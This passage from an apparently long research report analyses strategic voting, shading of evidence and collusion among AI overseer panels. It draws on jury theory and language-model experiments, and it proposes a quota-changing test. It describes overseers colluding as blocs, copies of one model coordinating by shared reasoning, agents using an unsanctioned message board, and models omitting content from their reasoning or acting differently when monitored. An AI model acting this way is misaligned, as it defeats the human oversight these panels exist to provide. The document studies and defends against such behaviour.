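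The increase comes from pooling, where the algorithm makes one prediction for both signals instead of a separate prediction for each. Sometimes noise makes approval after a bad signal look worse than it is, and a player relying on the separate prediction would reject the reform. In some of these cases the algorithm pools the signals, and because approval is profitable on average, the player approves despite the bad signal. The share of bad reforms that pass rises from 44% to 53%, and the share of good reforms that pass rises from 69% to 75%. If the algorithms always had to make separate predictions, players would approve exactly half the time after a bad signal, as in the Nash equilibrium.

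Noise also helpfully removes the equilibrium in which nobody ever approves. If the other player never approves, the true gain from approving is zero, so a player tries it whenever the sampling error is positive. The result concerns a stylised learner with two signals, but it suggests that imperfect learning can worsen shading under unanimity instead of preventing it.

### Evidence from trained systems

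*Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest language-model experiment to a panel reward. The experiment rewarded models when the majority of several sampled answers was correct. To reduce noise, the method compares the majority's score with the score it would have had without a given answer. An answer therefore produces a training signal only if it is pivotal, meaning that it belongs to the leading group and that group leads by a single vote.

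On mathematics problems, a model with eight billion parameters trained this way on groups of four answers did somewhat better during training than one trained on individual correctness. Its individual answers were also more accurate, so it showed no sign of sacrificing them for the group. But the experiment gave the model little reason to shade, because every sample started from the same question, with no private evidence, and all wrong answers were treated as equally bad. Tang and colleagues found that a much larger model gained less clearly, probably because its majority was already right about 90% of the time and few single answers could change the outcome.

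Distorted outputs did appear in an older kind of ensemble. In *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023) trained groups of neural networks to minimize the error of their averaged prediction. Some networks learned to predict too high and others too low, so their biases cancelled out in the average. Subtracting each network's constant bias typically removed about half the disagreement between them. Leaving out a few networks at random greatly increased the error, because the remaining biases no longer balanced.

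Five networks trained together also did worse on new data, classifying 62.7% of test images correctly, compared with 68.1% for five trained separately. This differs from strategic voting because the networks had no private evidence and their distortions did not improve the average. But it shows that when training scores only a group's combined output, individual members can stop giving their own best estimates.

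None of these experiments trains overseers who hold private evidence on a panel's verdicts and then checks whether they suppress danger signs. The gradient formula shows which way such training pushes, but not whether a large model would follow so weak a push when its earlier training may favour plain answers. This could be tested directly with the panel of three, where the panel reward penalises an overseer by 0.015 for flagging on a danger sign if the quota is two, but rewards the same flag by 0.33 if the quota is three and everything else is unchanged. If overseers trained under the two quotas came to treat danger signs differently, the voting rule would be the only possible cause.

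## Overseers with aims of their own, alone or together

Overseers with a common interest misreport to help the panel reach a decision they all want, while an overseer with different aims may misreport to pull the decision away from what its colleagues or the developer want. If it differs only in its decision threshold, it still responds to evidence and agrees with the others when the evidence is strong. If it wants a particular outcome, such as approval for every action by a certain agent, its reports provide no evidence.

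### Different thresholds and exaggeration

Li, Rosen and Suen, in *Conflicts and Common Interests in Committees*, analyse a committee of two whose members hold private evidence of varying strength and know each other's thresholds. For some combinations of evidence, one member wants to accept a proposal and the other to reject it. They call this the disagreement zone, and it rules out truthful reports.

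Suppose a developer asks two overseers for the odds that an action is unsafe, each judging by its own evidence, and that safe and unsafe actions are equally common. The developer multiplies the two odds and blocks the action if the product exceeds 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. The lenient overseer wants to block only above even odds, a probability of 50%. If the strict overseer reports truthfully, the lenient one can get exactly the decisions it wants by dividing its own odds by three. The strict overseer wants to block above odds of 1 to 9, a probability of 10%, so it has the same reason to triple its odds. If both do so, the distortions cancel out, and each then needs a factor of nine to get its way. If both use nine, each needs 27, and so on without end.

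A cleverer formula for combining the reports would not help. If a rule reacts to every small change in the reports, some cases lie exactly on the border between blocking and clearing. An overseer that prefers one decision at that border gains by exaggerating slightly, so it reports truthfully near the border only if it is indifferent between the two decisions there. Two overseers with different thresholds cannot both be indifferent given the same evidence. Li and colleagues prove that if a deterministic rule has an equilibrium in which stronger evidence never counts the wrong way, each overseer's evidence affects the decision only through broad, ordered categories. A vote is the simplest case, with two categories.

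Overseers still exaggerate when they vote, by moving the cutoff above which they flag. Suppose that one flag is enough to block and that each overseer's suspicion score is the probability of danger on its own evidence, with every value from 0 to 100% equally likely. The lenient overseer's threshold is again 50%, and the strict one's is now 25%. An overseer's flag matters only if its colleague clears, and a clearance from a colleague with cutoff $t$ multiplies the odds of danger by $t/(2-t)$. The lenient overseer's cutoff $a$ and the strict one's cutoff $b$ therefore satisfy

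$$\frac{a}{1-a}\cdot\frac{b}{2-b}=1,\qquad \frac{b}{1-b}\cdot\frac{a}{2-a}=\frac13,$$

where the right-hand sides are the odds at the two thresholds.

| Situation | Lenient overseer flags above | Strict overseer flags above |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 50% | 25% |
| Paired with a colleague that has the same threshold | 67% | 50% |
| Paired with each other | 84% | 31% |

Any overseer in a pair flags less readily than it would alone, because a flag overrides whatever its colleague has seen. When a lenient overseer is paired with a strict one, their cutoffs are 53 points apart, compared with 17 points when each is paired with a colleague like itself. The lenient overseer raises its cutoff to compensate for a colleague that flags too readily, and the strict one lowers its cutoff in response. An engineer who inferred the overseers' values from their votes would think those values differ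 much more than they do.

The mixed pair is still worth having. For a developer who shares the strict overseer's values and counts a false alarm as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 3, the expected loss per action is 0.38 with the strict overseer alone, 0.35 with the mixed pair and 0.31 with two strict overseers. Li and colleagues prove more generally that for any plan to let one member decide alone, there is a voting rule that both members prefer, however far apart their thresholds are.

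A finer scale can recover some of the lost detail, but the conflict limits how fine it can be. In the scoring games that Li and colleagues study, the odds at neighbouring cutoffs must differ by a factor greater than the ratio of the members' threshold odds. For thresholds of 50% and 25%, that ratio is three, so if evidence ranges from 100 to 1 against danger to 100 to 1 in favour, the two overseers can use at most ten grades. The limit falls to six grades for thresholds of 50% and 10%, and to four for 50% and 1%. Offering more grades does no harm, since members in sharp conflict can use only the highest and lowest.

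### One adviser and cheap talk

Detail is also lost when a single overseer advises a human decision-maker. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed sender advising a receiver with different preferences. Economists call this *cheap talk* when messages don't directly affect either side's payoff and nobody can verify them. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only which of several intervals its evidence falls in.

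In a standard example, the danger of an action is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and a developer wants to give it a matching amount of human review. The overseer wants 0.05 more review than the developer does. It can then convey at most three levels of danger: below 0.13, from 0.13 to 0.47, and above 0.47. The developer sets the amount of review at the midpoint of the reported interval, which is 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. An overseer that sees a danger of exactly 0.13 wants 0.18, which is halfway between the first two responses, so it is indifferent between the two messages. The upper intervals are wider because an overseer that always wants more review is less credible when it reports high danger.

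If the difference is 0.01, seven levels are possible. At 0.25 or more, the developer ignores the overseer in the only equilibrium. Even when useful messages are possible, there is always an equilibrium without communication, because a developer who expects empty reports ignores them, and the overseer then has no reason to send meaningful ones.

*Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) shows that, in this same example, a small chance of replacing the message with a random one can benefit both the sender and the receiver at almost every level of bias. The receiver is left in some doubt about the message, which can make a biased sender willing to reveal more.

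In these models, everyone knows how the sender's preferences differ from the receiver's. A developer rarely knows an AI overseer's threshold precisely, and would have to estimate it from the overseer's decisions on cases with known answers.

### An overseer that wants one outcome

Suppose an overseer gains $V$ whenever an action goes ahead, safe or not. Clearing the action instead of flagging it changes the outcome only when the overseer's vote is pivotal, so the expected gain is $V$ times the probability of that. In a majority panel of eleven whose other ten members are each right 70% of the time, the gain is

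$$V\binom{10}{5}(0.7)^5(0.3)^5\approx0.10\,V.$$

This overseer has no use for the evidence that a pivotal vote provides, so its chance of being pivotal affects only how much it can expect to gain from a false report. If it gains nothing from honesty, any chance of being pivotal is reason enough to clear every action. The share of unsafe actions that pass then rises from 7.8% to 15%.

The probability that a vote is pivotal matters when the overseer places some value on honesty, either because training has made it prefer honest reports or because the developer rewards them, a remedy discussed in a later section. In a panel of 101 independent members, a single vote is pivotal about once in 77,000 cases. If an approval is worth a million points to the overseer, an honesty reward of 14 points outweighs the expected gain from a false report. In the panel of eleven, the reward would have to be about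 103,000 points.

But the figure for 101 members depends heavily on their accuracy. If a case is so unclear that each member is right only half the time, each vote has an 8% chance of being pivotal. If one case in a hundred is like this, the average chance of being pivotal rises about sixtyfold, to roughly one in 1,250. So if the panel sometimes meets cases that confuse everyone, adding members weakens the incentive much less than the simple calculation suggests.

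### Overseers that vote as a bloc

Several overseers that want the same outcome have far more influence than one. The table shows a panel of eleven in which a bloc of members always votes to clear and the rest report what they see. The bloc is decisive when the other members' votes don't settle the result on their own.

| Members in the bloc | How often the bloc is decisive | Unsafe actions that pass |
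|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.8% |
| One | 10% | 15% |
| Two | 25% | 27% |
| Three | 44% | 45% |
| Four | 67% | 67% |
| Five | 88% | 88% |

If misreporting carries no penalty, these overseers don't need to coordinate, because each will clear every action for its own reasons. Coordination matters when a penalty would deter each overseer from misreporting alone. Suppose three overseers have seen danger signs in an unsafe action. Each gains $V$ if the action passes and incurs a penalty of $0.2V$ for clearing it. If the others report honestly, an overseer has only a 10% chance of changing the result by clearing the action, so it flags it. If all three clear it together, they change the result 44% of the time, and each gains $0.24V$ on average after the penalty.

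No member of this bloc gains by leaving it. If the other two vote to clear, the third's vote is pivotal 25% of the time, which is worth more than the penalty. Honest reporting and the bloc are both Nash equilibria, and a developer who checked only that no single overseer could gain by misreporting would have missed the second. With a penalty of $0.3V$, all three members still gain by staying together, but each would do better to leave, so the bloc lasts only if something holds them to the plan.

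A *strong equilibrium* is a set of strategies that no group can profitably change together. *Aggregation of Antagonistic Contingent Preferences* (Deng, Tao and Wang, 2024) uses an example with the same signals as the earlier panel of three to show that the tests for individuals and groups can disagree in both directions. In a very large panel that decides by majority and whose members share a common interest, informative reporting fails the test for individuals because of the pivotal argument. It passes the test for groups because the panel is already right almost every time, so no group can gain appreciably by changing its reports. When every member always votes the same way, the strategies pass the test for individuals but fail the test for groups, because the whole group can gain by starting to follow its evidence.

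Deng and colleagues then add a minority that wants the opposite decision in every state. In oversight, these members would want unsafe actions to pass and safe ones to be blocked. With signals that are 70% accurate, a very large majority panel has a strong equilibrium with reliable decisions only if more than 71.4% of its members share the developer's aim. At exactly that share, the 70% of aligned members who flag an unsafe action make up only half of the panel, so the action can pass if everyone else clears it. Deng and colleagues also prove that when the two groups are close enough in size, no reasonable mechanism has such an equilibrium.

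A minority that can't organise itself fully is less dangerous. Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregating Information and Preferences with Bounded-Size Deviations*, calculate how large a coalition such a panel can withstand. They use a concept, also applied to peer prediction in *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025), that rules out profitable changes only by groups up to a given size. For 70% accurate signals, their formulas give these limits:

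| Members who share the developer's aim | Largest coalition withstood, as a share of all members |
|---|---|
| More than 71.4% | Any size |
| 65% | 20% |
| 60% | 13% |
| Just over 50% | 10% |

The protection can require the aligned overseers to misreport some of their own evidence. In one equilibrium for the case where 60% of the panel is aligned, the other 40% flag every action. If the aligned members followed their evidence, 58% of the panel would flag a safe action and wrongly block it. They therefore withhold slightly more than 44% of the danger signs they see, so that just under half the panel flags a safe action and 63% flags an unsafe one. An opposed coalition would have to switch more than 13% of the panel from flagging to clearing before an unsafe action could pass.

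These limits apply to panels so large that chance hardly affects the vote, and small panels are more fragile. If two members of an eleven-member panel (18%) always vote to clear actions, the share of unsafe actions that pass more than triples. The calculation also assumes that the aligned members know how many opponents they have and how those opponents vote.

An overseer that always prefers approval is easier to offset than one that opposes the developer in both states, because its votes are predictable. Deng and colleagues note that majority voting can still produce the informed majority's decision when the opposing preferences are fixed in advance. If a developer knew that three of eleven overseers always clear actions, lowering the number of flags needed to block an action from six to four would cut the share of unsafe actions that pass from 45% to 5.8%, but would block 19% of safe ones.

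### What would let models coordinate

Copies of one model may need less to collude than human conspirators, who usually have to find each other, agree on a plan and trust one another to carry it out. The copies share the same weights, the numbers learned in training, so whatever inclines one copy to approve an unsafe action inclines the others too. If a developer uses three copies for extra safety, all three may vote as a bloc.

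Copies might also coordinate by reasoning alone. An overseer that treats its colleagues' votes as fixed sees a 10% chance of changing the result. But a copy may reason that the other two face the same problem and will adopt the same policy it does. If safe and unsafe actions are equally common, a copy that has seen a danger sign then estimates a 32% chance that a policy of always clearing would change the result. This is below 44% because the other two may have seen safe signs and would have cleared anyway. A penalty of $0.2V$ would deter the first overseer but might not deter the copy. Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to treat a choice as settling what one's copies do, and a model could act on either view.

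Repeated interaction can also lead to coordination. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes simulations in which simple learning programs that set prices came to charge more than competition would allow, without communicating or being told to collude. According to the paper, collusion is easier when a few participants meet repeatedly, observe each other's behaviour, have much to gain and can punish anyone who defects, and when outside monitoring is weak. A fixed panel of three models that judge thousands of cases and see each other's votes would meet some of these conditions.

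Models may also communicate when developers believe they can't. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board in July 2026, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. The agents often seemed to understand messages that gave very little context. METR suggests this may be because they were instances of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. They were taking a test of hacking skill, not serving as overseers, so the incident isn't evidence of how often panels collude. It does show that a developer should verify that a panel's members are isolated instead of assuming it.

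### Countermeasures and detection

Idowu and colleagues sort anti-cartel measures into five groups: penalties, rewards for members who report a scheme, monitoring and audits, rules of interaction that make coordination harder, and independent governance. They propose a counterpart of each for AI systems. In one simulation they cite, collusion between pricing programs fell almost to zero as the penalty for high prices increased. Rewards for reporting a scheme give each participant a reason to defect first. They should be most useful against blocs like the one with the $0.3V$ penalty, whose members already have some reason to leave, and least useful against copies that all decide alike.

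Enforcement is harder with models than with companies. Idowu and colleagues point out that investigators may be unable to trace a joint outcome to any particular agent, and that a developer can slightly modify a penalised model and redeploy it as a new one. Collusion is also hard to distinguish from useful cooperation. In the earlier panel of three, for example, one overseer that always voted to clear improved the panel's decisions. Voting records alone would not establish collusion, because correlated honest errors can also make overseers vote alike.

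Some researchers look for collusion inside the models instead, using *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested probes on committees of three to eight language-model agents that discussed a case and then voted, with some members secretly instructed to push for the wrong option. Researchers usually score a probe by the chance that it ranks a random colluder above a random innocent agent, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Earlier work had reported scores close to 1, but in those tests the instruction to collude had gone to all the colluders and no one else.

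Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the instruction but refused it. A published probe could not distinguish them from colluders, scoring 0.46. Their own best probe scored 1.00, but this fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction from the text the model was processing, so it had mostly been detecting the instruction. They trained another probe on agents that had chosen freely whether to collude, and it scored 0.73 without the instruction. At a setting that raised false alarms in 1% of innocent cases, it caught 45% of attempts to collude. If one panel decision in a hundred involved an attempt, fewer than a third of its alarms would be correct.

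In a further test, Mohsin and Rahman trained the collusive goal into the models and gave them no instructions. Overseers with aims of their own would be more like these agents. The probes scored 0.995, even on messages the agents wrote before any of them had publicly argued for the wrong option. This is encouraging, but the researchers chose the goal and trained it in deliberately, and the probes may have picked up other traces of that training. An aim that arises by accident in ordinary training could be harder to find.

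## Whether people and language models vote strategically

Economists have run laboratory experiments to test whether people vote as jury theory predicts, usually with coloured balls as the evidence. Many participants do vote against their own evidence when the theory predicts it, but often not for the reasons the theory gives. The evidence on language models is more limited and also hard to interpret, because their votes can look strategic when the cause is bias, shared error or pressure from peers.

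### Juries in the laboratory

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) reported the first test of the theory. Groups of three or six people made a jury-like decision, and each member had a private clue about the right verdict. Some groups decided by majority, while others needed a unanimous vote to convict. Some also held a straw poll first.

Under unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted to convict even though their own clue pointed to innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. Under majority rule, participants generally followed their clues. Contrary to their theory, however, juries in the experiment convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule.

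*Strategic Thinking in Jury Decisions* (Çelebi and Penczynski, 2023) reports a later experiment that helps explain the mismatch. A red urn stood for guilt and a blue one for innocence, and each juror drew a ball that had a two-in-three chance of matching the urn's colour. Conviction required every juror to vote red. A correct verdict paid €2 and a wrong one €0.20. The table shows the results for independent draws, from the presentation *Strategic Reasoning in Jury Decisions*, beside the equilibrium predictions for two-in-three accuracy.

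| Under unanimity | Three jurors | Six jurors |
|---|---|---|
| Votes to convict after an innocent sign, predicted | 32% | 66% |
| The same, observed by Çelebi and Penczynski | 32% | 36% |
| Innocent defendants convicted, predicted | 16% | 21% |
| The same, observed by Çelebi and Penczynski | 16% | 2% |
| The same, observed by Guarnaschelli and colleagues | 19% | 3% |

In juries of three, people voted almost exactly as predicted. In juries of six, they voted against their evidence much less often than predicted, and requiring a unanimous verdict magnified the difference. If jurors always vote to convict when their evidence points to guilt, and do so 66% of the time when it points to innocence, each votes to convict an innocent defendant 77% of the time, and all six do so 21% of the time. If the 66% falls to 36%, those rates fall to 57% and less than 4%.

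The same change makes the jury acquit guilty defendants more often. By this calculation, the predicted jury acquits 51% of them and the observed jury about 76%. If six overseers all had to approve an action and behaved like the observed jurors, they would let few unsafe actions through but block about three-quarters of the safe ones.

Guarnaschelli and colleagues could account for both the individual votes and the verdicts in groups without a straw poll by allowing for mistakes. They used *quantal response equilibrium*, in which people choose better options more often than worse ones and expect others to do the same. Under unanimity, a single mistaken vote to acquit prevents a conviction, so even occasional mistakes reduce the number of convictions.

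Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity, with and without free communication before the vote. When participants could not communicate, the rules led to clearly different outcomes, broadly as theory predicts. Communication reduced these differences and improved decisions under every rule, because participants mostly told each other what they had seen.

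### How people reason about a decisive vote

Because a vote against one's own evidence does not show the reasoning behind it, Çelebi and Penczynski made each juror a team of two people and studied the messages the partners wrote to each other. Two research assistants sorted the messages by depth of reasoning. People at level 0 vote at random, those at level 1 follow their own sign, and those at level 2 choose the best vote assuming the other jurors are at level 1. One level-2 participant wrote: "I'd take red, because if anyone else takes blue it'll be blue anyway".

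Of the classified messages from the 96 participants, 21% were at level 0, 49% at level 1, 29% at level 2 and 2% at level 3. The levels predicted votes well. After an innocent sign, level-1 jurors voted to convict 3% to 9% of the time, depending on the version of the game, and level-2 jurors did so 91% to 100% of the time.

Counting votes alone overstated how common strategic reasoning was. In the six-person juries with independent draws, 36% of votes after an innocent sign were to convict, but Çelebi and Penczynski put the share of effective strategic voters at 18%. Random voting probably explains much of the gap. The problem was also harder to think through in larger juries. As the jury grew from three to six, level-2 reasoning fell from 32% to 27%, and random voting rose from 14% to 28%. Equilibrium theory predicts the opposite trend, with jurors in larger juries voting to convict more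 often despite an innocent sign.

Esponda and Vespa (2014), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory*, replaced the other voters with computers so that participants didn't have to guess how other people would vote. A participant knows how many of the ten balls in a jar are red and how many are blue. One ball is drawn at random, and the participant votes on its colour without seeing it. Two computers that are given the ball's colour also vote. If the ball is red, both vote red. If it is blue, each votes blue with a stated probability and red otherwise. The participant earns $2 if the majority is right.

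The best vote is always blue, because a participant's vote changes the result only when the computers disagree, and they can disagree only when the ball is blue. Suppose six of the ten balls are red and each computer votes blue on a blue ball half the time. A participant who votes red, the more likely colour, wins 70% of the time, and one who votes blue wins 90% of the time. The equivalent in an oversight panel would be two colleagues who flag every unsafe action and some safe ones, so a disagreement between them proves that the action is safe.

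In Esponda and Vespa's 2012 working paper, 79% of participants who received no feedback still failed to vote strategically after several rounds. Detailed feedback after each round lowered the figure to 50%, and some participants still made the mistake even after getting hints about when a vote matters.

Esponda and Vespa then showed a new group the computers' votes before asking people to vote, and only 22% failed to draw the right inference. When the people who had succeeded did the version with hidden votes, 79% of them failed. Those who failed could learn from a disagreement they saw but did not consider what one would imply if it happened.

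Other experiments fit the theory better. Esponda and Vespa recount that Battaglini and co-authors found that uninformed voters often abstain and leave the decision to better-informed ones, as the swing voter's curse predicts, and that uninformed voters offset the votes of known partisans. Ward, in *Essays in Experimental Economics*, reports that a large portion of participants acted as if they understood being pivotal in several variations of the jury game, but largely failed to do so in another.

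But people can make the right choice without reasoning strategically. Esponda and Vespa point out that someone on a unanimous jury may vote to convict just to avoid being the one who decides the case. Morton and Tyran argue that leaving decisions to better-informed voters is probably a social norm. The experiments with known computer strategies or recorded messages are therefore better evidence about reasoning than votes alone. They suggest that roughly a fifth to a half of people reason strategically, depending on the task and the feedback.

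### Language models in elections and negotiations

Language models might do better, since many were trained on the jury literature and can carry out the calculation. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 600 elections that tests a related skill. In each election, a model receives a preference ranking of three to five candidates, the ballots of four other voters, a voting rule and a tie-breaking order. The model then casts the fifth ballot.

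Suppose, for example, that the candidate with the most first choices wins and that ties go to B. Two voters have chosen A and two have chosen B, while the model prefers C, then A, then B. An honest vote for C leaves A and B tied, so B wins, but a vote for A elects A, which the model prefers to B. A program tries every possible ballot to determine whether a misreport would help and which one would help most. In half of the elections, no misreport would help, so strategic voting can be distinguished from indiscriminate misreporting.

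The paper contains no results from language models. A full run, with four models and four styles of instruction, would produce 9,600 responses, but Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues report only reference points for judging them. A voter that is always honest never finds a profitable misreport. A voter that picks ballots at random finds one in 22% of the elections where one exists, and submits a pointless misreport in 93% of the others. They do cite a study of simpler systems by Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, which covered more than 100,000 neural networks that had limited information about the other voters. The networks learned to manipulate some rules fairly easily, such as the Borda count, which gives candidates points for their places in each ranking, but struggled with instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the weakest candidate round by round.

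Even a perfect score on this benchmark would be weak evidence of how a model would vote on an oversight panel. The benchmark's voter sees every other ballot and may want a different result from the other voters, so it only has to find the ballot that gives it the best outcome. An overseer on a panel with a common interest sees no other votes and has to work out what a split among them would imply about the case. Esponda and Vespa's participants show how much these two skills can differ.

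*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) reports votes cast by language models. Three copies of a model each represented a different group and were told to get the best payoff for it. One copy proposed a plan, all three voted, and each group received a fallback payoff if the plan failed. In games where the groups' interests conflicted, copies of GPT-4.1 passed 15 of 24 proposals under majority rule, and all 15 came at one group's expense. When all three copies had to agree, they passed two of 24, and both benefited every group.

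A second model, Qwen3-Next-80B, played only under unanimity. Across 120 final votes, it approved all 37 proposals that helped every group. In the other 83, the representative of the group that would have lost always voted no. In a screening test, the model had also voted correctly on all 12 ballots where its vote decided the outcome. But each voter saw its payoff from the plan next to its payoff from the fallback, so it only had to compare two numbers.

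The proposers had a harder task because they had to anticipate how the others would vote. In 60 games, a proposer who knew that a plan needed three yes votes still reached a mutually beneficial agreement only six times. When Ali also showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31. Two of the four plans helped everyone, so a random choice would have put such a plan to the vote half the time. The model may have been failing to think through the others' votes, but Ali warns that the improvement does not show how it used the counts, and it could simply have picked a plan marked with a three.

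Neither study directly tests whether a model on a panel with a common interest reasons from the assumption that its vote is pivotal. Ali lists private information among the conditions that remain unmeasured, and without private information, panel members can't infer anything from each other's votes.

### Errors that look like strategy

Some language models already behave like overseers who suppress danger signs. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models as judges of feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Most accepted over 96% of the feedback that human experts had labelled valid, but rejected less than 25% of the feedback labelled invalid. The judge that rejected the most, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback.

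Pivotal reasoning can't explain this leniency, because each model judged alone and the researchers combined the verdicts afterwards. A bias towards agreement is a more likely cause. Developers who look only at overall accuracy may also have missed the problem because bad feedback is rare. About 7.5% of the items were invalid, so a judge that accepted everything would be right about 92.5% of the time.

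A majority vote of the 14 models rejected 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting an item when at least four judges objected raised this to 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. If each judge had independently rejected 25% of the invalid items, a majority vote would have rejected about 4% of them and the four-vote rule about 48%. The actual results are much closer together, which suggests that the judges tended to catch and miss the same items.

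Statisticians often express this overlap as an effective number of votes. If the errors of $n$ equally accurate judges have an average pairwise correlation of $\rho$, their average vote is as variable as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.3, eleven overseers are worth fewer than three. Nine are worth two, the number in the title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, when the correlation is about 0.44.

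Correlated errors, which can be mistaken for collusion, also weaken the incentive to shade. In the earlier panel of twelve, where all must approve, an overseer with a danger sign could infer from eleven independent approvals that the odds favoured safety by about 4,800 to 1. If the other eleven always gave identical reports, their approval would be worth only one safe sign, which would cancel the overseer's own danger sign and leave even odds, with no reason to prefer approval. A model that understood this would shade less on a panel of near-copies than on a diverse one.

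Pressure from peers can push votes the other way. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu (2026) had six open-weight models judge whether content was unsafe, first alone and then after messages from six simulated peers, who either asserted the wrong label or abstained. When the peers abstained, the average model wrongly flagged 56.5% of safe items, and the panel did better than its average member. When the peers asserted that the items were unsafe, the average model flagged 87.5% of safe items, and the majority vote was wrong on every one.

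The models followed pushes towards "unsafe" about 75% of the time and pushes towards "safe" about 17% of the time. This asymmetry could come from caution as well as conformity. An overseer with a low threshold for answering "unsafe" could show the same pattern while sincerely treating its peers' messages as evidence. Hu and Qu also found large differences among proprietary models, so a developer would have to test the particular models on a panel.

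One dishonest member can have a similar effect on honest ones. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), groups of language-model agents tried to establish a fact by pooling what they had observed in a story, and only two of the roles had observed the decisive part. A majority voted for the truth in 72.5% of 360 runs. When one agent was deceptive, the figure fell to 14.2%, not counting the deceiver's vote. False testimony led some members to the wrong answer and left others unsure. Their votes were wrong but may well have been sincere, so an investigator looking for misreporting in the votes could accuse the wrong agents.

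### Changing only the quota

Comparing an overseer's reports when it works alone with its reports on a panel can show that it behaves differently in a group, but not why. It might be reasoning about the case where its report decides the outcome, or it might just take less care when others share the responsibility. A sharper test keeps the panel and the evidence fixed and changes only the quota, which is the number of flags needed to block an action. Strategic reports often change with the quota, but bias and honest error should not.

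A version of the experiment based on Esponda and Vespa's computer voters would have clear predictions. An overseer has two colleagues who flag every unsafe action and half of the safe ones, but the overseer cannot see their reports. Half of all actions are unsafe, and allowing an unsafe action is as bad as blocking a safe one. The overseer's own evidence is a danger sign that appears in 90% of unsafe actions and 40% of safe ones. The experimenter states all of this in the instructions and varies only the arrangement in the first column.

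| Arrangement | Chance of danger if its vote decides | Sincere overseer | Strategic overseer | Overseer biased towards clearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It decides alone | 69% | Flags | Flags | Clears |
| Three flags block | 90% | Flags | Flags | Clears |
| Two flags block | 0% | Flags | Clears | Clears |
| Two flags block, but each colleague is right 70% of the time in both states | 69% | Flags | Flags | Clears |

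Only strategic reasoning predicts a switch between the second and third rows. The last row controls for other effects of the quota. For example, an overseer that dislikes sole responsibility may react to the number of votes required, but it has no reason to treat the last two rows differently. Those rows have the same quota and differ only in what a split between the colleagues means.

The experimenter should state each time how bad each of the two errors would be. Otherwise, a model might take a high quota as a hint that the developer especially dislikes false alarms, and sincerely adjust its decision threshold. The cases should also look like ordinary oversight work, because a model that recognises a textbook jury problem may give the textbook answer but still follow its own evidence when it reads an agent's log.

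Two further versions would show whether an overseer is unable to vote strategically or unwilling to. In the first, the overseer learns before reporting that its colleagues have disagreed. If it then clears the action, but flags it when the reports are hidden, it shares the weakness of Esponda and Vespa's participants. In the second, the experimenter asks for the probability of danger if the colleagues disagree, without asking for a vote. A model that answers correctly but still flags the action when it votes understands the argument and chooses to report its own evidence.

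Such tests need relatively few trials. If a change of quota lowered the rate of flagging from 90% to 80%, about 200 independent trials under each quota would detect it four times out of five. Detecting the effect through the panel's accuracy would take many thousands of trials, as in the earlier panel of three. However, the test would miss a model whose training has made shading a fixed habit, as would comparing the model's reports when alone with its reports on a panel.

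### What written reasoning can add

Çelebi and Penczynski learned more from their participants' messages than from the votes. Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer, so an investigator could sort this reasoning in the same way, looking for arguments about what a decisive vote would imply. A model that writes such an argument and then votes against its own evidence has probably misreported strategically.

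The absence of such an argument is much weaker evidence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

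The news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026) states that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way would take such a student about six minutes. The pivotal argument for a panel of three is much shorter than the reasoning GPT-6 Astra's problems require, so a current model could plausibly work it out without leaving a trace in its text.

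Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. An overseer's reasoning about a single case is usually short, which makes such omissions easier to sustain. AISI tested models only with explicit instructions to omit content and gave no figures for how often they do so in ordinary use. It also found that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored, so the quota test should include cases in which the model has no sign that anyone will read its reasoning.

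Written reasoning can still help explain an effect that the quota test has found. The experimenter can repeat the test but require the model to give its verdict immediately, without written reasoning. If the model stops responding to the quota, it probably needed the written steps, and a monitor that reads them has a chance of catching strategic reports. If the model still responds to the quota, it is either working out the argument internally or following a learned rule about quotas, and the monitor would have to rely on the model's votes.

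## Choosing the rule, the ballot and the discussion so that honesty pays

A developer who can't tell whether overseers report strategically can choose a procedure under which strategic and honest overseers would report the same thing. Some of these procedures don't reward individual reports and rely instead on what the overseers already want from the panel's decision. They differ in what the developer has to know and in how much disagreement among overseers they allow.

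### Setting the quota

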